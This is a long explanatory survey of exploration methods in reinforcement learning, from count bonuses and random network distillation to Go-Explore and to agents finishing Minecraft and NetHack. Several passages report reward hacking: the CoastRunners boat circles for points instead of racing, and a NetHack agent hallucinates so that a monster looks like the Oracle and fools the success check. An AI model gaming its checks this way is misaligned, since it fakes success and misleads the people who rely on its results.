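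Within 50 million frames of training, an agent with the bonus learned to move through 15 of the 24 rooms in the first level of Montezuma's Revenge. One run reached 6,600 points, and Burda and colleagues list the method's average as 3,700. Across 60 games, the actor-critic algorithm A3C failed to do much better than random play in 15 without the bonus and in 10 with it.

The quality of the counts depends on the density model. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) replaced the simple model with a neural network. It notes that the theory requires the model to learn more slowly over time, just as each new visit changes the proportions in a true count less and less.

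### Curiosity as prediction error

Another way to detect unfamiliar situations is to have a network predict what will happen next and use its error as the bonus. If $\phi(x)$ is a list of numbers describing screen $x$, the bonus for taking action $a_t$ is

$$i_t = \left\|\hat{\phi}(x_t, a_t) - \phi(x_{t+1})\right\|^2,$$

where $\hat{\phi}$ is the prediction. The network gets better at predicting familiar events, so their bonus shrinks.

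Predicting every pixel would reward the agent for watching irrelevant details, such as leaves moving in the wind. In 2017, Deepak Pathak and colleagues had the system learn a more selective description by training a network to predict which action the agent had taken between two consecutive screens. The leaves don't help predict the action, so the network doesn't need to include them in $\phi$.

One experiment used a Doom map of nine rooms joined by corridors, where the only reward was for reaching a vest. Starting about 270 steps away, A3C with curiosity learned the route, but A3C alone failed. From about 350 steps away, the curious agent succeeded in roughly two thirds of its training runs, and A3C alone never did. When noise covered 40% of the screen, the curious agent still found the vest from the nearer starting point, but a version that predicted pixels did much worse.

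The agents were looking for one fixed place, and exploring the map thoroughly was enough to find it. Montezuma's Revenge also requires the agent to survive traps and decide where to use its keys.

### The noisy television

Using prediction error as an exploration bonus has a well-known weakness. If a maze contains a television showing random static, no network can learn to predict the next picture, so the bonus never shrinks and the agent may stop in front of the screen instead of looking for the exit.

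In Montezuma's Revenge, Burda and colleagues found that one agent with a prediction-error bonus kept moving back and forth between two rooms because the outcome stayed unpredictable. The game used sticky actions, which sometimes repeat the agent's previous action, so an agent at the edge of a room couldn't tell whether its next step would take it into the next one. The agent averaged 400 points, compared with 2,497 for PPO without a bonus.

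One possible solution is to reward improvement in the agent's predictions rather than prediction error. Static never becomes more predictable, so the agent would soon earn nothing for watching it. But measuring improvement takes a lot of computation, which makes the method hard to use at scale.

Pathak and colleagues described only what the agent can affect, which helps as long as the agent can't affect the television. It may not help if the agent has a remote control, because pressing a button then changes the picture, so the picture contains information about the action.

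### Random network distillation

Burda and colleagues' solution was to give the network a different prediction task. Random network distillation (RND) uses two networks that both look at the current screen $x$. The target network $f$ has random weights that never change, and its output means nothing in particular. The predictor $\hat{f}$ trains on the agent's experience to produce the same output. The bonus is

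$$i_t = \left\|\hat{f}(x_t) - f(x_t)\right\|^2.$$

Suppose the target outputs (0.3, −0.8) for a new screen, and the predictor outputs (0.1, −0.5). The error is $0.2^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.13$. After the predictor has trained on many similar screens, it might output (0.28, −0.77), and the error falls to about 0.001.

The target always gives the same output for the same screen, so no unpredictable outcome causes a lasting error. An agent at the edge of a room sees one of two familiar screens next, and the predictor can learn the target's output for both.

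RND also treats death differently for its exploration bonus and for the game's own points. If future bonuses stopped counting at a game over, the agent might avoid a dangerous jump that could lead to a new room. RND therefore adds up future bonuses across episodes, so an agent that dies loses only the time it takes to get back. It adds up points only within an episode, because otherwise an agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die and repeat. The critic learns a separate value for each kind of reward and adds them together.

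Most of the experiments used about two billion frames. These are the average scores:

| Game | PPO | PPO with next-screen prediction bonus | PPO with RND | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
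| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |

Random network distillation (RND) was the first method to beat the human average in Montezuma's Revenge without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. One run visited all 24 rooms, finished the first level and scored 17,500. Agents trained only on its exploration bonus, without the game's points, still found more than half of the rooms. But RND made little difference in Gravitar and Solaris and never scored in Pitfall!.

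Burda and colleagues concluded that RND is good at local exploration, such as learning what happens when the agent touches an object. Agents trained with it rarely discovered that saving keys would bring rewards much later. Once the agents had collected the rewards they knew how to get, they often spent their time near danger, for instance by jumping back and forth over a skull. These moments may still have earned a bonus because the agents had seen fewer of them than safe ones.

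*Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) criticises the bonus as hard to interpret, because it isn't a count of visits and how fast it shrinks depends on how the predictor learns. If it shrinks too soon, the agent may stop visiting a room before it has explored what lies beyond.

### Never Give Up and Agent57

Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, deal with the shrinking bonus by measuring novelty over two periods. Their agent keeps a memory of the situations it has met in the current episode and empties it when a new episode starts. If $n$ is roughly the number of similar situations in this memory, the episodic bonus is $1/\sqrt{n}$. RND supplies a factor $\alpha$ for novelty over the whole of training, and the full bonus is

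$$i_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} \cdot \min\{\max\{\alpha, 1\},\, 5\}.$$

If $n = 4$ and $\alpha = 3$, the bonus is $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$. As the situation becomes familiar over many episodes, $\alpha$ may fall below 1, but the formula then uses 1, so the bonus is still 0.5. The agent therefore always has a reason to revisit a familiar room once per episode, and it may find something new from there.

The memory stores situations as features that help predict the agent's actions, as in the Doom experiments. The researchers illustrated the need for this with a maze in which each piece of wall randomly takes one of five colours at every step. A maze with 200 pieces of wall could look $5^{200}$ different ways, so an agent that treated each combination of colours as new would never run out of new situations.

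An exploration bonus that never disappears would keep distracting the agent from the score. Never Give Up therefore trains a family of policies in one network. Policy $j$ learns from the reward $e_t + \beta_j i_t$, where $e_t$ is the game's reward and $i_t$ is the bonus. One policy has $\beta = 0$, so it is trained only on the game's reward, but it can learn from the experience the exploring policies gather.

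Never Give Up averaged about 10,400 points in Montezuma's Revenge and 8,400 in Pitfall!, a game in which no earlier method had scored without demonstrations or hand-made features. But it did poorly in some ordinary games. In Surround, which R2D2 plays perfectly, it was about as good as random play.

Agent57 made three main changes:

- It uses separate networks to estimate the game's reward and the bonus. In a small test, a room contained a coin that earned a point and ended the episode. The best way to score is to take the coin at once, but the best way to collect bonuses is to avoid it and visit the rest of the room. A single network struggled to learn both when the bonus was large.
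- It chooses which of 32 policies to use at the start of each episode. The policies differ in how much they value the bonus and how far ahead they look, with discount factors from 0.99 to 0.9999. The choice depends mainly on which policies have recently scored well, with some random choices so that others get a chance.
- It traces errors back through 160 steps rather than 80, which helped most in Solaris.

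Agent57 beat the human reference in all 57 games. MuZero had earlier fallen short in six, but its median human-normalised score was higher than Agent57's 1,933% because it did much better in many of the easier games.

The last game was Skiing, for which Agent57 needed 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of continuous play. In Montezuma's Revenge, it averaged about 9,350 points, slightly less than Never Give Up. Agent57 improved on earlier agents by playing competently across the whole collection, rather than by exploring that one game better.

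Ecoffet and colleagues object that Agent57's tests were too easy because they did not include sticky actions. The published scores are also the best that each agent reached during training, a way of reporting that had already inflated CURL's results on Atari 100k. These are fair reasons to doubt scores slightly above the human reference, but they can't explain the large gains in games where earlier agents had learned nothing.

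Later work greatly reduced the amount of play needed. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes MEME, a successor to Agent57 that beat the human reference in every game within 390 million frames. In Alien, MEME averaged 83,683 points after a billion frames, compared with 3,094 for Agent57 after the same amount of play. Agent57 reached 252,890, but only after 90 billion frames.

### Go-Explore: return first, then explore

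Ecoffet and colleagues blame the slow progress in Montezuma's Revenge on two other problems, which they call "detachment" and "derailment." In detachment, an agent finds a promising area, the bonus there shrinks, and the agent forgets how to get back. Derailment happens when an agent tries to return, but the random actions it takes to explore make it fail along the way.

Their method, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of places it has reached and repeats four steps:

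1. Pick a place from the archive, with a preference for promising ones.
2. Return to it by loading a saved copy of the emulator's state.
3. Explore from there with up to 100 random actions, repeating the previous action 95% of the time so as to move in a consistent direction.
4. Add any new places to the archive. If the program has found a better route to a known place, replace the old one.

In the game with 20 choices, Go-Explore could return to the furthest point it had reached and try one more choice, which would be right half the time. This would take about 40 steps on average, compared with 2.1 million for random play. If it had to repeat the earlier choices each time instead of loading a saved state, it would need about 420.

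The program shrinks each frame to a small, coarse grey image and treats frames with identical images as the same place, or "cell". If the cells are too fine, almost every frame counts as a new place, and if they are too coarse, different rooms fall into the same cell. The program therefore adjusts the image size and the number of grey levels as it runs, to get close to a set number of cells with frames spread evenly among them.

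This phase produces a list of actions that works only if the game behaves exactly as before. A second phase turns this list into a policy that can cope with sticky actions. The agent first practises from a point near the end of the recorded route. Once it does as well as the recording, it starts a little earlier, and so on back to the beginning, so at every stage it is close to a reward it has already learned to reach.

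The resulting policies averaged 43,791 points in Montezuma's Revenge, where the best earlier result with sticky actions was 11,618. In Pitfall!, they averaged 6,954, slightly above the human reference. *Go-Explore* (2019) had already reported almost the same score in Montezuma's Revenge, 43,763, for an earlier version of the method.

Go-Explore scores much higher when people choose which features of the game it tracks. In another experiment, the researchers defined a place by the room, the player's position, the level and the keys the player holds, using small hand-written programs to read these from the screen. The average score rose to 1,731,645, which beats the human world record of 1.2 million. Without the time limit of 400,000 frames, a little under two hours, one agent often passed 40 million.

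### What each method needs

Loading saved states is a considerable advantage, because a person playing on a console can't do it. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that it is reasonable, since researchers already train most agents in simulators and the final policy plays without it. They also built a version that returns to a place by playing, using a policy trained with PPO to follow the best known route from cell to cell. The same policy can also explore, and it found over four times as many new cells as random actions did, because an agent that has learned to cross one obstacle can cross similar ones.

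The table compares average scores in Montezuma's Revenge:

| Method | Score | Loads saved states in training | Hand-made knowledge of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-error bonus | 400 | no | no |
| Pseudo-counts | 3,700 | no | no |
| RND | 8,152 | no | no |
| Agent57 | 9,350 | no | no |
| Never Give Up | 10,400 | no | no |
| Go-Explore | 43,791 | yes | no |
| Go-Explore, returning by playing | 97,728 | no | yes |
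| Go-Explore with game knowledge | 1,731,645 | yes | yes |

The amount of training and the test rules differ, so small gaps in score mean little. But every score above 11,000 in the table depends on saved states, hand-made knowledge or both. Go-Explore scored 97,728 with hand-made knowledge but no saved states, so it doesn't need saved states to do well, but this score can't be used to judge how well it would do without either. The scores of RND and Never Give Up are therefore more relevant as evidence about general agents than the world record, even though they are much lower.

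### Reward shaping

Designers can also make rewards less sparse by adding points for progress, which is called reward shaping. In the game with 20 choices, they might give the agent a point for each correct choice. This requires the designers to know something about the game, and the agent may find a way to collect the extra points without making progress.

The best-known example comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. People play it to finish the race, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course. In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to maximise the score. It found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, ran into other boats and never finished, yet its score was about 20% higher than the average human player's. OpenAI had used the game's score as a stand-in for winning the race, but the agent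 could get a high score without finishing.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems finding unexpected solutions. In one, a game-playing agent sought out drugs that make its character hallucinate, which let it appear to succeed at its task.

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to add rewards without changing which policy is best. The designer gives every state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which might measure how close the state is to the goal. For moving from $s$ to $s'$, the agent receives an extra reward of

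$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over an episode of $T$ steps, the potential of each state along the way appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. These cancel, which leaves

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential is zero whenever the game ends, the extra rewards add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$. This sum depends only on where the agent started, so it shifts every policy's return by the same amount and can't change how the policies rank.

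Suppose the potential is the number of correct choices so far, the discount factor is 0.99, and the agent can undo a choice. Going from 5 to 6 gives a reward of $0.99 \times 6 - 5 = 0.94$, and going back gives $0.99 \times 5 - 6 = -1.05$. After discounting, an agent that goes back and forth once loses about 0.10 in total, exactly as much as it would lose by waiting at 5 for two steps. With a reward of 1 for each step forward and no penalty for stepping back, it could earn points forever by going back and forth. The boat in CoastRunners could do much the same, since each circle took it back to where it had been.

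Ng and colleagues also proved that any extra reward of another form will change the best policy in some game. Other forms can still be useful, but designers have to check what their agents do with them. A potential-based reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but if the potential rises towards a dead end, the agent may take much longer to find that policy.

The bonuses described earlier don't have this safe form, because they depend on the agent's history rather than on the state alone. This helps explain why an RND agent may jump over skulls instead of looking for points. Never Give Up and Agent57 avoid the problem by including a policy that ignores the bonus.

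Some games already reward intermediate progress. Craftax, a survival game made for research, rewards the agent for each new achievement, such as making a tool or defeating a type of enemy. Cornelisse (2026) trained an agent on Craftax from scratch using PPO and an LSTM, and after 20 billion steps it earned 71% of the maximum possible return (*Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax*).

### Amber Eye in Slay the Spire

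Slay the Spire is a single-player card game in which the player climbs a tower, fights monsters and adds cards to a deck. A run involves many hundreds of decisions, and one bad fight can end it. If the only reward is for winning, a beginner who almost always loses has very little to learn from. Even a win doesn't show which earlier card choices helped.

In *Amber Eye*, 8e9f describes a program that plays the game on its hardest setting as the Ironclad, one of its characters. It learns in much the same way as AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, which combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. The network started with almost no knowledge of the game. Training on wins alone stalled, so the developer also rewarded progress through the tower and the health the character had left.

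Rewarding health could have hurt the agent's play, because good players often give up health for stronger cards. The final results suggest that it did little harm. After 13.8 million training games, which took about a month on a desktop computer, Amber Eye won 90 of 100 test games, including 19 in a row. Given the sample size, its true win rate is probably between about 83% and 94%.

Amber Eye also had a large search budget. It could examine 262,000 positions before each move, and a game took it between 30 and 60 minutes. It did not know which cards or events the game's random number generator would produce next. General models do much worse so far, winning at most 20% of runs at the hardest setting, as Chen (2026) reports in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*

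Search may not be essential for playing this type of game well. *AlphaDefect* (Chen, Yu and Komiyama, 2026) trained a separate network with PPO for each of six characters in the sequel, Slay the Spire 2. At the highest difficulty, the networks won 62–77% of runs without search, choosing the action they rated best, and 68–80% with search. Human players of all levels won 11–20% of the runs they uploaded. The sequel has different cards and difficulty settings, so these results don't show whether AlphaDefect or Amber Eye is the stronger player.

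## Minecraft and NetHack, where information is hidden and reward is rare

A Slay the Spire player can see the whole battle and mainly doesn't know which cards and events will come next. In Minecraft and NetHack, most of the world is also out of sight, and a player may need thousands of correct steps to reach the goal. Reinforcement learning has produced impressive partial results in these games, but the agents that recently finished them either used language models to write programs or used a search that could go back and try again.

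### What the two games hide

Minecraft is a survival and building game set in a landscape of blocks, which the player digs up and turns into tools. NetHack, first released in 1987, is a dungeon game that draws its map in text characters. Both generate a new world for each game, so an agent can't rely on remembering locations from earlier games.

A Minecraft player sees only what is in front of the character, and diamonds lie deep underground. In NetHack, the map of each level appears only as the player explores it. Some doors are hidden, and monsters keep moving when they are out of view. The descriptions of potions and scrolls change from game to game, so a player who finds a murky potion doesn't know at first what it does.

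Neither game gives frequent, reliable feedback on progress. Minecraft has no score that measures how close the player is to a diamond, so researchers have to invent one. NetHack has a score, but Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) point out in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* that a higher score doesn't always mean the player is closer to winning.

The games differ most in what happens after a mistake. A Minecraft player who dies starts again in the same world and has a few minutes to recover any dropped items. In NetHack, death ends the game, and the next one starts in a new dungeon. Suppose winning NetHack requires surviving 1,000 dangerous moments. A player who survives each with probability 0.999 wins with probability $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. At 0.99, the player wins about once in 23,000 games.

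### Twelve steps to a diamond

Long before the recent completed games, researchers used a single diamond as the standard goal in Minecraft. A player usually gets one like this:

1. Chop a log from a tree.
2. Turn logs into planks.
3. Turn planks into sticks.
4. Make a crafting table from four planks.
5. Make a wooden pickaxe from three planks and two sticks.
6. Use it to mine cobblestone.
7. Make a stone pickaxe from three cobblestones and two sticks.
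8. Make a furnace from eight cobblestones.
9. Mine iron ore with the stone pickaxe.
10. Smelt the ore into iron ingots, using wood or coal as fuel.
11. Make an iron pickaxe from three ingots and two sticks.
12. Find a diamond and mine it with the iron pickaxe.

Most of these steps can't be skipped. A wooden pickaxe destroys iron ore without yielding any, and a stone pickaxe does the same to diamonds. An agent that completed each step 90% of the time would get a diamond in 28% of its games ($0.9^{12}$).

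Even the first step, breaking a log, is hard to do by chance. It takes about three seconds by hand, and the player has to hold the button down throughout. At 20 actions a second, that is 60 actions in a row. An agent that decided at random on each action whether to hold the button would succeed in about one attempt in $10^{18}$.

### Four routes to the diamond

The MineRL contests, which William Guss and colleagues started in 2019, gave entrants more than 60 million steps of recorded human play. Agents could also practise for up to eight million steps, about four and a half days of play. They earned one point for a log, more for later items and 1,024 for a diamond. No entry found a diamond that year. In 2021, the organisers added an easier track that allowed hand-written code, and entrants in that track found one.

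OpenAI's Video PreTraining (VPT), which Bowen Baker and colleagues described in 2022, used far more human play. Plenty of people post Minecraft videos online, but the videos don't show which keys the player pressed. VPT worked around this in four steps:

1. Paid players recorded about 2,000 hours of play along with their key presses and mouse movements.
2. A network learned from these recordings to infer the player's action at each moment. It could look at the frames after the action as well as those before, which makes this much easier than deciding what to do next.
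3. That network labelled about 70,000 hours of online video with its best guesses.
4. A second network learned to copy the labelled actions, which is behaviour cloning.

The resulting agent could chop trees and make simple tools. The researchers then trained it with reinforcement learning in the game, rewarding it for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. They also penalised it for moving away from the copied behaviour, so training maximised roughly

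$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \rho\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{copy}}\,\|\,\pi\big)$$

where $R$ is the return, $\pi_{\text{copy}}$ is the policy that copies people, $\pi$ is the new policy and $\rho$ sets the size of the penalty. Without it, the agent tends to forget skills that don't bring a reward yet. An agent learning to chop trees could lose the ability to smelt iron long before it had any iron to smelt.

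The final agent got a diamond in about 20% of ten-minute episodes and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. The human players got a diamond in about 15% and the pickaxe in 12%. Reinforcement learning earned almost no reward without the behaviour copied from videos, so VPT's success depended heavily on those videos.

DreamerV3 learned without recordings of human play. It collects experience from the real game and also practises inside its own learned model. Hafner and colleagues gave it a reward of 1 the first time it obtained each of 12 items in an episode. Every training run found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play, while none of the other algorithms they tested found any. However, they made the controls easier by letting the agent craft an item with a single action and by making blocks break faster, which largely removed the problem of holding the button down.

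Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap described in 2025, learned instead from 2,541 hours of recorded human play and never practised in the game. It first learned a model that predicts how the screen changes after each action, then learned to copy the recorded players and predict when they had completed a task. Finally, it practised inside that model, using the predicted task completions as its reward. In the real game, it made an iron pickaxe in 29% of hour-long episodes and got a diamond in 0.7%.

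| Agent | Human recordings | Practice in the game | Controls | Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MineRL entries, 2019 | 60 million steps | up to 8 million steps | simplified | none |
| VPT | 2,000 hours with actions, 70,000 without | yes | mouse and keyboard | 20% of ten-minute episodes |
| DreamerV3 | none | 100 million steps | simplified, faster digging | in every training run |
| Dreamer 4 | 2,541 hours with actions | none | mouse and keyboard | 0.7% of hour-long episodes |

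VPT and DreamerV3 used reinforcement learning in the game itself, while Dreamer 4 used it only in a learned simulation of the game. Their success rates don't give a fair ranking because their controls and time limits were so different. DreamerV3 obtained diamonds without human recordings, and Dreamer 4 did so without practice in the game, so neither is strictly necessary. All three agents also received rewards for intermediate steps, so none had to discover the whole sequence from a single reward at the end.

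### Giving the agent a picture of its goal

VPT and the Dreamer agents needed someone to choose which items to reward. Pantograph's *A General Goal-Conditioned Minecraft Model* (2026) describes Pan, a network with four billion weights that receives a picture of its goal. The picture might show a house with a new wooden floor or a longer cobblestone wall.

Pantograph, a robotics company, trains such an agent from video by treating a later frame of each video as the goal of the earlier part. If a player sets out to build a tower but falls into a cave, the agent can still learn from the video how to get into a cave. This method, called hindsight relabelling, provides goals without a hand-written reward function.

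The network learns a value function, which estimates roughly how likely the goal picture is to appear later in the video. It can learn this without a record of which keys the player pressed. It then learns to control the game from a smaller set of recordings that include the actions. The value function makes this second stage much easier. If moving towards a door raises the estimated chance of reaching the goal from 0.2 to 0.5, the agent can learn to prefer that move even if it won't reach the goal for another minute.

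Pantograph found that Pan could fight monsters, look for particular objects, build structures and cross difficult obstacle courses, all for goals it had not specifically trained on. These results show that Pan can pursue a wide range of goals, whereas finding a diamond tests whether an agent can complete one long chain of steps. Pan can act only in Minecraft, so its generality is limited to that game.

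### Four Gemini agents kill the Ender Dragon

A diamond is an early milestone in the full game, which players usually consider finished when they kill the Ender Dragon. To reach the dragon, the player builds a portal to the Nether, a fiery underworld, and collects blaze rods and ender pearls, which combine to make Eyes of Ender. The eyes lead to an underground stronghold and open a portal there to the End, where the dragon lives. MineDojo, a 2022 paper that introduced a Minecraft platform of the same name, listed killing the dragon, starting from bare hands, as a "moonshot" goal.

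*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes a run in which four agents beat the game in 27 hours and 14 minutes. Each agent was a copy of a general coding agent using Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon model. They started in a randomly generated world on Easy difficulty, with a one-paragraph objective and no instructions on strategy.

Each agent played by writing short JavaScript programs for Mineflayer, an open-source library that controls a Minecraft character, and didn't use the screen, a keyboard or a mouse. A program might make the character walk somewhere and mine all the iron nearby. When the program finished, the agent read a text report on the character's health, position and belongings, then wrote the next one. Half of the programs ran for less than 34 seconds. The team wrote 2,783 programs before the dragon died, and 22% of them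 ended in an error.

The agents received no reward and did no reinforcement learning in the game. They relied on what the model had already learned about Minecraft and Mineflayer, and on notes they wrote and shared during the run. Nineteen minutes in, for instance, one agent warned the others about a fault in Mineflayer's crafting commands. All four agents later used a short workaround for the fault, which appeared in 655 of their programs.

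Mineflayer also removed much of the partial observability. It reported nearby blocks even when they were behind solid rock, along with the dragon's internal state, which a human player can't see at all. The agents still had to search for anything further away, including the stronghold. An Eye of Ender flies towards the nearest stronghold when thrown, so one agent threw two eyes from different places and recorded their flight. A throw gives a starting point $P$ and a direction $u$, and the stronghold should be where the two lines cross:

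$$P_1 + t_1 u_1 = P_2 + t_2 u_2$$

On a flat map, this gives two equations for the two unknown distances, $t_1$ and $t_2$. One throw started at (17.5, −164.5) and travelled in the direction (0.324, −0.946). The agent calculated that the lines crossed about 1,280 metres along that path, at (432, −1376). The portal room was 43 metres from there.

The agents died 605 times, mostly because of monsters. An agent's first death would have ended its game in NetHack, but in Minecraft the agents mainly lost equipment and time. One agent drowned while carrying all twelve Eyes of Ender, and a teammate collected them two and a half minutes before they would have disappeared.

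The team opened the portal to the End after a little over 13 hours, but needed another 14 to defeat the dragon. The agents died 69 times in the fight. For much of that time, crystals on top of tall pillars kept healing the dragon to full health. About 21 hours into the run, one agent pointed this out and worked out how to reach the crystals by stacking dirt. Destroying the crystals is standard advice for this fight, so the model had very probably met it in training, but that evidently wasn't enough for the agents to use it at the right moment.

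By comparison, people take a median of 45 hours to finish the game, according to HowLongToBeat figures cited by Faldor and colleagues. But the four agents spent a combined total of about 109 player-hours, and monsters do less damage on Easy than on Normal or Hard. The model's work up to the win would have cost about $1,040 at standard list prices, or half that at the introductory price.

This was a single run, so it doesn't show how often the team would succeed. Faldor and colleagues also mention two other recent dragon kills by AI agents. A Claude Opus 5 agent killed the dragon on Normal difficulty with 37 high-level Minecraft tools, and another system did so in a fixed world on Peaceful difficulty, which removes most hostile monsters. The Gemini agents were the first to succeed from a random world without game-specific tools supplied by people, apart from Mineflayer and its route-planning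 add-on.

Other long runs have gone less smoothly. In a 141-hour Minecraft test described in Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*, OpenAI's model got further than any other AI system, but it spent several hours growing potatoes after an exploding monster killed its character.

### Why hand-written bots led in NetHack

To win NetHack, the player has to take the Amulet of Yendor from the bottom of the dungeon, carry it back up, travel through several other worlds to the Astral Plane, and offer it at the right altar. Players call this "ascending". *Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026) reports that two bots had ascended by 2020, on an earlier version of the game. One did so in 2019 by predicting and manipulating the game's random numbers, a trick that developers soon blocked.

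A 2021 NetHack contest at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, compared hand-written bots with agents that learned to play. No entry won the game, but the hand-written bots' median score was more than four times that of the neural networks. A programmer can tell a bot to eat when hungry or retreat when badly hurt, while a learning agent has to discover such rules from changes in its score, often after a fatal mistake.

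Researchers later modified the winning bot, AutoAscend, to record which of its strategies was active at each moment, then trained networks on a large number of its games. When they combined this with reinforcement learning, the networks played better than earlier neural agents, but even with so many examples they didn't match the bot. Since copying the bot helped, some of the difficulty seems to lie in finding good behaviour.

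### The agent that hallucinated its goal

Klissarov and colleagues (2024) used a language model to supply some of the missing knowledge. Their method, Motif, shows the model two short messages from the game and asks which describes the better situation. A separate network then learns to give each message a number $r$, such that the probability of the model preferring message $a$ to message $b$ is

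$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}}$$

If $r$ is 2 for "You kill the jackal" and 0 for "You see here a rock", this probability is 0.88. A reinforcement learning agent in NetHack then receives $r$ as an extra reward. An agent trained only on this reward reached a higher game score than one trained on the score itself, which fits the view that the score is a poor guide for learning.

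In a NetHack experiment included in a collection of anecdotes by Dharna and colleagues, the agent's task was to find the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. The program that checked for success looked for the Oracle's symbol next to the agent on the screen. In NetHack, a hallucinating player sees monsters as randomly chosen other creatures. The agent learned to kill and eat a hallucinogenic fungus, then stand beside a monster without attacking until the monster looked like the Oracle.

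The trick worked because the success test used the observation instead of the state. The screen showed the Oracle next to the agent, although the creature was still an ordinary monster in the game's memory. Partial observability usually makes a task harder, but here it gave the agent an easier way to earn the reward.

### Language models with ready-made skills

Training gives language models a lot of information about NetHack, but they progress slowly when they have to choose every step. Cupiał and colleagues wrote 78 skills for them, such as exploring a level, fighting a nearby monster or leaving a shop. Each skill is a short program that carries out many basic actions and returns control when it finishes or something unexpected happens, such as the character losing health.

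They tested 14 models without any training on the task. Each one played with basic actions only, with skills only, and with both:

| Average over 14 models | Basic actions | Both | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress towards winning | 0.69% | 1.88% | 1.98% |
| Deepest dungeon level | 1.19 | 2.79 | 2.88 |
| Cost per game | $4.35 | $1.36 | $0.59 |

"Progress" estimates how often a human player who got that far would go on to win. All three versions had the same map memory and list of belongings, so the improvement came from the skills. GPT-5, the strongest model in the test, reached the fourth level in 84% of games with skills and 3% without. The models were still far from finishing the game.

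The researchers also trained two small models with PPO inside NetHack, using changes in the game score as the reward. After the same number of training updates, the average improvement in dungeon depth was 7.2 times as large with skills as with basic actions, and 8.6 times as large with both. Part of this advantage may come from extra play, because one decision to explore can cover many steps of the game. Still, reinforcement learning in the game clearly worked better after programmers had handled the small decisions.

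Better memory also helps. In *PRO-LONG*, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) left the models' weights unchanged but gave coding agents a complete log of everything they had seen and done, which the agents could search by writing code. The log keeps details that a summary might leave out, including ones that matter a thousand moves later. The best single game reached 25.7% on the same progress measure, compared with 20.6% for the best previously published result.

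The best result rose to 40.8% when an agent could play five games with the same random seed and keep its log. This is an easier test than five unfamiliar dungeons, because the agent could use what it had learned from earlier deaths in the same dungeon.

### GPT-6 Astra's completed game

*An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra won a full game of NetHack in September 2026. The model played through a text terminal on a public server and ascended after 37,140 turns. As far as Kenny could find, no language-model agent had done this before.

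Kenny had been trying to get models to win since at least January, when the plan was to build a careful harness by hand. Astra wrote its own instead, and Kenny didn't even read the code. The harness turned the terminal's output into more structured information and let the model choose several actions at a time, with checks so that it didn't continue blindly if something changed. Small programs handled routine work, and the model kept its notes in files instead of in one very long conversation.

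Astra also had access to NetHack's source code. Ryan and colleagues call reading the code almost a rite of passage for serious players. The agent could look up the exact rules for monsters, items and traps, but the code doesn't contain the layout of a particular dungeon, so the agent still had to explore to find out where the monsters were.

Astra nearly won on its first attempt and won on its third, but three games are too few to estimate its win rate reliably. It played a dwarven Valkyrie, a sturdy fighter and one of the easier characters for beginners. The win came from a model that already knew the game and could write useful tools, with no reinforcement learning inside NetHack as far as Kenny describes it.

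### How Antithesis made winning routine

Two months later, Ryan and colleagues reported a much more reliable way to finish the game. Their company, Antithesis, sells software that looks for bugs by running a program repeatedly with different inputs. Antithesis had used NetHack as one of its test problems from the start, because finding a sequence of key presses that wins the game is much like finding a sequence of inputs that crashes a program.

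The system depends on a virtual computer on which the same inputs always produce the same result. Like Go-Explore in Atari, it can return to a saved point if the character dies. A player who must survive 1,000 dangerous moments, with a 99% chance of surviving each, would almost never win by playing straight through. A search that can retry each moment would need only about 1,010 attempts in total.

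Saving and retrying isn't enough by itself, because the number of possible games is enormous and most make no useful progress. AI agents therefore wrote code that describes part of a winning strategy, and the search found the rest. For instance, the code might set the goal of getting stronger before going deeper, and the search would find moves that achieve this in a particular dungeon.

Antithesis's system found a winning path within five minutes for nearly 80% of random seeds. For the seeds it solved, the median time was under two minutes. It could also win with any type of character, whereas earlier winners needed an easy character and some luck.

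A winning path is a list of inputs for one dungeon, chosen after the search has revealed how the random events turn out. A person playing on a server has to decide without that information and can't undo a fatal move. The result therefore shows that a winning route can be found quickly in most dungeons, but not that an agent could win most of them on its first try, so it isn't directly comparable to Astra's win. The system also relies on search and doesn't learn a policy through reinforcement learning.

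### Craftax, a smaller game that runs much faster

Full-size Minecraft and NetHack are slow to simulate, so studying learning from scratch in them takes a lot of computing. Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) thought that existing test games were mostly either too slow, like these two, or too simple, like Procgen. They built Craftax to run quickly on graphics processors while keeping resource gathering, crafting and a dungeon full of monsters. They also rewrote the older, simpler game Crafter to run up to 250 times as fast. In this version, PPO could train for a billion steps in under an hour on one graphics processor and reach 90% of the best possible reward.

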